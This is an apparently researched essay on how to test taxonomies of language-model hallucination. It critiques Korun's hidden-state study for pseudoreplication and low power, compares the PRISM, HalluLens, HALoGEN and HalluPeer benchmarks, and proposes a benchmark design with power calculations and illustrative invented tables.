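### What happens when tokens count as evidence

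Korun also ran the tests treating all 900 tokens per type as independent. On hidden states, these tests gave significant results 4 to 16 times as often as the tests on prompt averages.

With 60 tokens per prompt, even a within-prompt correlation (ρ) of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95. When there is no real difference, a test that ignores this effect would give false positives about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

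The 16-fold figure is imprecise. It comes from a comparison of types 2 and 3 on similarity to the nearest cluster, which was significant in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with tokens and one of 20 (5%) with prompts. If one more run had been significant with prompts, the ratio would have been 8. The ratio also compares how often the test was significant, so it doesn't mean that the effects looked 16 times too large.

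### Twenty runs of the same prompts

All 20 runs, 18 of which were significant, used the same 45 prompts. Those 18 results would be overwhelming evidence if each run had used new prompts. But if the 15 technical prompts happened to be unusual in some way unrelated to hallucination, that would affect every run. The reruns are useful for showing that the result is stable across random seeds, but they don't test whether other prompts of the same types would produce the same result.

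Korun's follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), demonstrated this problem. It rescaled the hidden states to give small differences more weight, then measured how evenly each token's similarity was spread across the clusters. With the original 15 prompts per type, this measure differed between types in 90% of runs. The difference between types 1 and 3 remained significant after correction in 13 of 20 runs and had the same direction in all of them.

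Korun then added 15 more varied prompts per type. With these, the measure differed between types in only 5% of runs, and the difference between types 1 and 3 remained significant after correction in one run. Before the new prompts, that difference had looked about as strong as the original study's static-norm difference between the same two types. The follow-up didn't retest the static norm, so nobody knows whether the original finding would have held up.

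The follow-up warns that reruns "cannot catch prompt-set artifacts", but it still relies on reruns elsewhere. It reports a first hint that types 1 and 2 differ in peak similarity to a cluster, and treats the direction of the difference as real because it appeared in 17 of 20 runs. Those runs all used the same prompts, so their agreement can't rule out a prompt-set artifact.

### Too few prompts to find no difference

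A test supports the claim that types 1 and 2 don't separate only if it could have detected a difference. Korun measures effects with the rank-biserial correlation, r. Across all pairs of one prompt from each group, r is the share in which the first group's prompt is higher minus the share in which it is lower. The static-norm effect between types 2 and 3 was 0.61, so the type 3 prompt had the higher norm in about 80% of pairs.

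Noether's formula gives the approximate number of prompts per group for 80% power at the 0.05 level as

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3r² ≈ 5.23 / r².

With 15 prompts per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about r = 0.59 or larger, which is the size of its largest effect. If the observed difference between types 1 and 2 is zero, as it was for the static norm, a rough 95% interval for r runs from −0.42 to 0.42. That interval includes differences larger than the hidden-state effect for type 3, which had a median size of 0.28. Twenty nonsignificant runs on the same prompts don't narrow the interval much.

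Korun suggests that at least 30 prompts per group would give 80% power to detect the hidden-state effect. By Noether's formula, 80% power for an r of 0.28 requires 67 prompts per group, and 30 would give only about 47% power.

The follow-up results fit the higher figure better. With 30 prompts per group, the hidden-state norm effects shrank to 0.21 (types 1 and 3) and 0.16 (types 2 and 3), and each remained significant after correction in only 4 of 20 runs. Detecting an effect of 0.21 would take about 119 prompts per group. The possible difference between types 1 and 2 on peak similarity was also 0.21. The follow-up attributes its weak results to the limited capacity of a small model, but it did not test a larger one.

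### Missing labels and rare words

The study lacks a manipulation check, meaning that nobody checked whether the outputs were hallucinations of the intended types. Korun acknowledges this limitation: "we engineer conditions, not outcomes."

In one published sample, the type 2 prompt "The bank announced record levels of" is supposed to lead GPT-2 to the wrong meaning of "bank". The model continued with "deposits" and then mentioned banks in London and Cairo. The continuation is clumsy, but it uses the financial meaning, which is surely the right one. If many outputs in the group were like this, the study compared vague prompts with ambiguous ones, and its results provide little evidence about whether two types of hallucination differ.

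Type 3's higher static norm may simply reflect rarer vocabulary, an explanation the study can't exclude. Type 3 prompts contain rare or invented terms, such as "xenoplasmic refractometry", and GPT-2 tends to continue them with rare words. Korun's earlier paper found a significant link between a token's norm and its information content, which is higher for rarer words, in 9 of 11 models. Korun attributes the higher static norm to rarer vocabulary and lists word frequency as a possible confounder.

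A static embedding is the same in every context, so the static norm depends only on which words GPT-2 generated. One type 3 prompt is about Khovanov homology and quantum groups, which are real mathematical topics. An accurate text about them would use mostly the same rare words as a hallucinated one, and would probably have a high static norm too.

Readers can make most of these criticisms because Korun published the hidden-state results for both prompts and tokens, along with sample outputs, the code and a long list of limitations. The follow-up also openly reports that the result behind its original framing disappeared with 30 prompts.

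## Designing a benchmark that can test a taxonomy

Korun's three types of hallucination looked less distinct once the follow-up study used new prompts. Even a lasting difference would have supported only part of the taxonomy, because a taxonomy makes four separate claims. Each needs its own test:

1. People can apply the categories consistently. Two people label the same errors independently, and the researcher calculates their agreement on each category.
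2. Prompts written for a category produce that kind of error. The researcher compares the category each prompt was written for with the error people find in the reply.
3. The scheme covers nearly all errors. The researcher counts how many errors people label "other".
4. The categories differ in more than name. Different models should be prone to different kinds of error, or a remedy should reduce one kind and leave another alone.

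### Four benchmarks

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort hallucinations by cause: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. They tested 24 models on 9,448 questions. HalluLens uses three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination and three existing benchmarks for intrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues ran 13 models on the new tasks.

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models to 10,923 prompts in nine settings, such as computer code, summaries and biographies. It classifies errors by likely origin. The training data contained the correct fact for type A errors, an incorrect or misleading version for type B, and neither for type C.

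In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews of scientific papers. The errors follow a scheme of nine broad types, divided into more specific ones. The data cover 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

| | Agreement per category | Intended against observed | Errors outside the scheme | Difference beyond the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Not reported | Omitted, since labels come before replies | Removed mixed questions | Passed in part |
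| Bang and colleagues | Omitted | Omitted, since the task sets the type | No "other" category | A hint only |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Types A and B can overlap | Omitted, since they sort errors afterwards | Removed ambiguous errors | Passed in part |
| Lin and colleagues | Experts reviewed overlapping definitions | Errors inserted to order | Removed "other" | A hint only |

### Agreement on category labels

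Overall agreement can hide a category that people can't apply consistently. Suppose two people sort 100 hallucinated replies into four kinds of error. For each kind, their specific agreement is twice the number of replies they both gave that label, divided by the combined number of times they used it.

| Error | First person | Second person | Both | Specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted false premise | 30 | 30 | 28 | 93% |
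| Invented source | 25 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 25 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Detail not in the text | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The two people can't reliably tell an invented source from a wrong fact, although their overall agreement looks respectable (76 of the 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.68). For example, a real article cited with the wrong year could be either. A rule such as "if the article exists, label the error a wrong fact" might solve this. If it doesn't, the two categories should probably become one.

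PRISM labels each question with one of the four causes. A language model chose the label after reading the question and its reference answer, and another step scored how clearly the question belonged to a single cause. Experts then reviewed the questions in two panels of 40, one for the two knowledge categories and one for reasoning and instructions. Wu and colleagues separated the panels to keep their standards from drifting. An expert could reject a mislabelled question, but the paper gives no estimate of how often two experts would have chosen the same category.

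Lin and colleagues checked their definitions for overlap by having language models compare 86,800 pairs of categories. The models flagged 434 pairs, and experts decided which to merge. The final scheme has 265 categories across all levels. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but definitions that look distinct can still be hard to apply to a sentence. For example, a wrong year seems to fit both "Number" and "Temporal", two of the nine broad types.

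HALoGEN's error types can overlap by design. Ravichander and colleagues point out that training data may contain both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims that he was born in Kenya. An error about his birthplace would then be both type A and type B.

The rules for assigning the letters also vary by task. When a model invents a meeting between two historical figures, the error is type A if the training data give both people's dates of birth and death. When it names the wrong university for a US senator, the error is type A if the data include a Wikipedia article with the right one. A program can apply either rule consistently, but "type A" means something different in each task.

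### Intended and observed errors

Suppose people read a model's replies to 75 prompts in each of the four invented categories and label every error without knowing the prompt's category.

| Prompts | Accepted false premise | Invented source | Wrong fact | Detail not in the text | Other | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 33 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Requests for sources | 0 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 43 |
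| Ordinary questions | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
| Summaries | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 60 |

Of the 105 errors, 77 (73%) are of the intended kind. Without this table, the researcher would report that the model invents sources on 43% of requests (32 of 75), when it does so on only 28%.

Some of the match is guaranteed, because a model can't accept a false premise unless the prompt contains one. Wrong facts are more interesting because they appear in every row and may be a general failure that all four kinds of prompt can trigger.

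Wu and colleagues fix the category in advance because they think human and model evaluators introduce bias when they judge outputs afterwards. That bias is real, but without a check on the outputs the category is only an assumption. For example, they illustrate missing knowledge with a passage that says Einstein was born in Paris. The small model Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning that he was born in Ulm, then answers "Paris" because the passage says so. The knowledge wasn't missing, and the answer is faithful to the passage.

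Whether knowledge is missing also depends on the model. On one PRISM task in the missing-knowledge category, a set of Chinese safety questions, Llama 3 8B scored 34% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90%, so most of the questions can't require knowledge that both models lack.

Inserting errors gives much more control. Lin and colleagues tell a model which type of error to write and choose sentences that suit that type, so that changes to numbers go into sentences that contain numbers. They then automatically discard any rewritten sentence that still means the same as the original. A sentence that passes this check could still be true of the paper, or wrong in a different way from the one intended.

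### Errors outside the scheme

In the table of 300 replies, people labelled 10 of the 105 errors "other", including 5 of the 15 errors in summaries. The scheme has no specific category for a third of the summary errors, even though the overall rate of about 10% seems tolerable.

The published benchmarks mostly remove such cases before anyone can count them. Lin and colleagues dropped the "other" category because they inserted errors by instruction, and an instruction has to specify what to insert. The multi-agent stage of PRISM cut 28,042 candidate questions to 14,582, and mixing categories was one of several reasons for rejecting a question. Ravichander and colleagues discarded statements whose support was ambiguous, then labelled 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the more capable models. Of these, 83% misused the source and 17% added outside information.

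A taxonomy can't fail a test if the researcher removes the errors that don't fit it. Prompts written for the categories also favour the taxonomy, because they mostly provoke errors its author already had in mind. Both decisions make sense for building a clean dataset, but a fair test of the taxonomy needs errors from ordinary use. If people label 100 of those errors and call 10 "other", the 95% interval for the share outside the taxonomy is about 6% to 17%.

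### A difference beyond the name

If the categories are distinct, a model's rank on one should not fully determine its rank on the others. Across PRISM's 24 models, rankings on wrong knowledge had a correlation of 0.68 with rankings on reasoning, but only 0.26 with rankings on instructions. If every category measured a single tendency to hallucinate, without noise, the correlations would be near 1.

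This is some evidence for the scheme, but weaker than it looks. With only 24 models, the rough 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap, running from 0.3 to 0.9 for the higher and from −0.2 to 0.6 for the lower. Also, many of the instruction errors, such as using a comma when told not to, aren't hallucinations under any of the usual definitions, so their different pattern is little evidence that there are several kinds of hallucination.

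Ravichander and colleagues also found that no single setting strongly predicts the others, although summarizing and simplifying a text gave very similar rankings. GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% across settings. The 86% comes from yes-or-no questions that the model must answer with a justification. The correct answer is always "yes" for one of the three kinds of question and always "no" for the other two. A model that habitually says "no" would therefore score well, and the best score went to RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models in the study. Low correlations with that setting may reflect models' answering habits rather than a separate kind of hallucination.

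HalluLens provides only limited evidence, because Bang and colleagues took the intrinsic results from other sources. GPT-4o hallucinated on 45% of the short factual questions it attempted, compared with 27% for Llama 3.1 405B, but it hallucinated less than Llama in summaries (1.5% compared with 3.9%). Llama declined to answer 57% of the factual questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama's greater caution might explain the reversal. For HalluPeer, Lin and colleagues found that LLM judges struggle with errors that require technical grounding. This suggests that some types of error are harder to detect, but not that the types have different causes.

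Remedies are a better test of a taxonomy than rankings because a researcher can apply them to the same prompts. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems and measured its error rates before and after.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (from the reasoning category) | 95% | 89% |
| Wrong knowledge | 43% | 67% |
| Missing knowledge | 12% | 30% |
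| Instructions | 35% | 62% |

They conclude that remedies act on particular components and can harm others. The result separates mathematics from the other three categories, but not those three from each other, since all three got much worse together. It also comes from one small model.

If a remedy reduces one kind of error but not another, the second kind may just be harder to fix. This objection applies to Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions and confabulations. A second remedy with the opposite pattern would answer it. For example, if web search reduces invented sources but not accepted false premises, and an instruction to check the question's assumptions does the reverse, difficulty alone can't explain both results.

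### A design for the four categories

A benchmark that tests the four invented categories could start with topics instead of prompts. The researcher would draw 100 topics at random from an encyclopedia, half of them well known and half obscure. Bang and colleagues similarly took 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten levels of prominence for their short questions, because models tend to do worse on obscure subjects.

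Each topic then has one seed prompt per category, each with a matched control that removes the feature being tested. The prompts for Norway and the European Union could be as follows.

| Category | Seed prompt | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" | "Why has Norway stayed out of the European Union?" |
| Request for sources | "List three journal articles on Norway's 1994 referendum." | The same request, with a reading list supplied |
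| Ordinary question | "In what year did Norway first vote on joining?" | The same question, with a passage that gives the year |
| Summary | "Summarize this article in three sentences." | "Copy out the three most important sentences." |

Using the same topics in every category keeps one from looking worse merely because its subjects are more obscure, and makes comparisons between categories more precise.

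The researcher sets aside 25 topics for writing the definitions, training the people who label replies and adjusting the scorer. Nobody runs the other 75 topics through a model until this work is finished. Ideally, somebody else writes some of the held-out prompts.

The wording of the prompts needs to vary too, but that doesn't require more replies. The researcher can write several phrasings for each category and assign them to topics at random, as Bang and colleagues did with ten ways of asking about invented things. Testing a full set of paraphrases on 15 or 20 topics would then show how much the wording matters.

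The work can proceed in two stages. In the first, one model answers the 300 held-out seed prompts and two people label every reply. Those labelled replies, together with a sample of errors from ordinary use, are enough for the first three tests. If people can't apply the categories, there is little point in paying for the second stage.

The second stage adds two models, the matched controls and two remedies (web search and the instruction to check assumptions). Four categories, three models and four conditions make 48 cells of 75 replies each, or 3,600 replies in total. An automatic scorer can label most of them. Its errors may differ from cell to cell, so people also label 30 replies in each of the 44 new cells, or 1,320 in total, and the researcher uses those labels to correct the scorer's rates.

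Before looking at any held-out reply, the researcher writes down what would count as failure. For example:

- If specific agreement on a category is below 80% after one revision of the definitions, merge it with the category people confuse it with.
- If fewer than 70% of the errors from a set of prompts are of the intended kind, don't name the rate after that kind.
- If people label more than 10% of ordinary errors "other", revise the scheme.
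- Treat two categories as distinct only if both remedies work in the predicted directions.

The thresholds are judgement calls, but fixing them early prevents the researcher from adjusting them later to save a favourite category. In the invented results above, summaries and requests for sources would both fail the second rule. Only 8 of the 15 errors on summaries (53%) and 21 of the 32 errors on requests for sources (66%) were of the intended kind.

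### How many seeds each question needs

The next table compares different numbers of seeds, with one reply per seed. The last column gives the smallest difference that would be detected 80% of the time between a category with a true rate of 50% and one with a lower rate, assuming the two categories have unrelated prompts.

| Seeds per category | 95% interval near 50% | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
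| 15 | ±23 points | 44 points |
| 75 | ±11 points | 22 points |
| 150 | ±8 points | 16 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | 10 points |

With 75 seeds, a researcher can estimate each category's error rate roughly and detect large differences between categories. Distinguishing an error rate of 50% from one of 40% requires about 390 seeds per category. If the categories share topics and a model's errors on two prompts about the same topic have a correlation of 0.2, that number falls by a fifth, to about 310.

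Testing remedies takes fewer seeds because each seed can be compared with and without the remedy. Suppose web search changes 33% of replies to requests for sources from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, while for false premises the figures are 10% and 5%. The error rate then drops by 30 points for requests for sources and 5 points for false premises. With 75 seeds in each category, the 95% interval for the 25-point gap runs from about 10 to 40 points. So 75 seeds can be enough to show that two categories respond differently to a remedy, even when they are too few to show which category is more common.

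### New seeds before reruns

If the budget allows more replies, it is usually better to spend it on new seeds. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.7, the intervals near 50% are roughly as follows.

| Replies per category | 75 seeds, rerun | A new seed for every reply |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | ±11 points | ±11 points |
| 150 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 300 | ±10 points | ±6 points |

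Reruns are tempting because seeds are slow to write, so the best way to save money is to write seeds faster. In this design, the researcher reads about a topic once and gets four prompts, four controls and the facts for checking them. A language model can also write drafts. Bang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and people judged 97.2% of a sample of 250 answers correct. If checking drafts brings the cost of a new seed down to twice that of another scored reply, it is best to collect one reply per seed at a correlation of 0.7.

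Results from the pilot topics can also help decide where to add seeds. If the model almost never errs on ordinary questions but accepts about half of the false premises, adding seeds for false premises will narrow the widest interval.

### Leaked questions and stronger models

A published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers. To avoid this, Bang and colleagues generate new questions for their extrinsic tasks for each evaluation. Across three sets of 5,000 short questions, the hallucination rate had an average standard deviation of 1.01 points. Choosing 5,000 questions at random would alone produce a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 points, so the new sets are about as hard as the old ones.

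Small sets can't be replaced so freely. With 75 questions and a rate near 50%, the standard deviation would be almost 6 points, so a model could seem to improve just because it got an easier set. Researchers should therefore compare models on the same set.

Another limit of regeneration is that the new questions are made the same way as the old ones, so a model trained on many questions about invented bookstores might learn to treat every unfamiliar bookstore as invented. Bang and colleagues also found that when a single model invented all the names, the results depended on which model it was. For example, Mistral Nemo was least likely to treat names it had invented as real. Bang and colleagues now use three models from different organizations to invent the names.

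They kept existing, fixed benchmarks for intrinsic hallucination because a language model asked to produce the correct answers might misread the source itself. In the four-category design, people would also need to check new summaries, so the category that uses them would take the most work to renew.

PRISM's questions about recent events go out of date. Wu and colleagues took them from news and papers published between March and November 2025, after the training data of most of the models they tested ended. Models released since then have probably been trained on some of that material, so a question labelled "missing knowledge" would test something else in those models, even if the benchmark itself never leaked.

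Stronger models also make a taxonomy harder to test because they produce fewer errors to classify. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on 11 of PRISM's 12 tasks about fictional things. By December 2024, GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of the summaries on the leaderboard that Bang and colleagues use. At that rate, a sample of 75 summaries would contain about one error on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Collecting 30 errors would take about 2,000 summaries.

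A researcher could switch to harder texts or weaker models, but either may change the kinds of error that appear. Ravichander and colleagues found 17 added-information errors in their sample of 100, and 11 of them came from one small model, OLMo 7B. When they labelled 50 more of that model's errors, 46% were of this kind. A taxonomy based on OLMo's errors would give prominence to a type of error that is fairly rare in better models.

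### Control and realism

Deliberately inserted errors may not resemble natural ones, so Lin and colleagues also tested whether their results carry over to authentic reviews. A detector trained only on inserted errors found every hallucination that experts had marked in those reviews. This result is encouraging, but it measures only the detector's sensitivity.

HALoGEN's coding prompts are closer to ordinary use because they come from questions that programmers posted on Stack Overflow, but the categories of the resulting errors are uncertain. To decide whether an invented software package was type B, Ravichander and colleagues searched for its name in training data. Only OLMo's training data were public, so they searched substitute datasets for the other models. They found 38% of OLMo's invented packages in its actual training data and 72% of Llama 3 70B's in a substitute. Those percentages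 may differ because of the models or because of the data searched.

Controlled prompts are the right choice for testing remedies for the four categories of hallucination, but testing for errors outside the scheme requires ordinary replies, which take a long time to label. If 5% of ordinary replies contain a hallucination, people would have to read about 2,000 to find 100. Reading only the replies that an automated scorer flags would be much faster, but the errors it misses may well be the ones that fit none of the categories.
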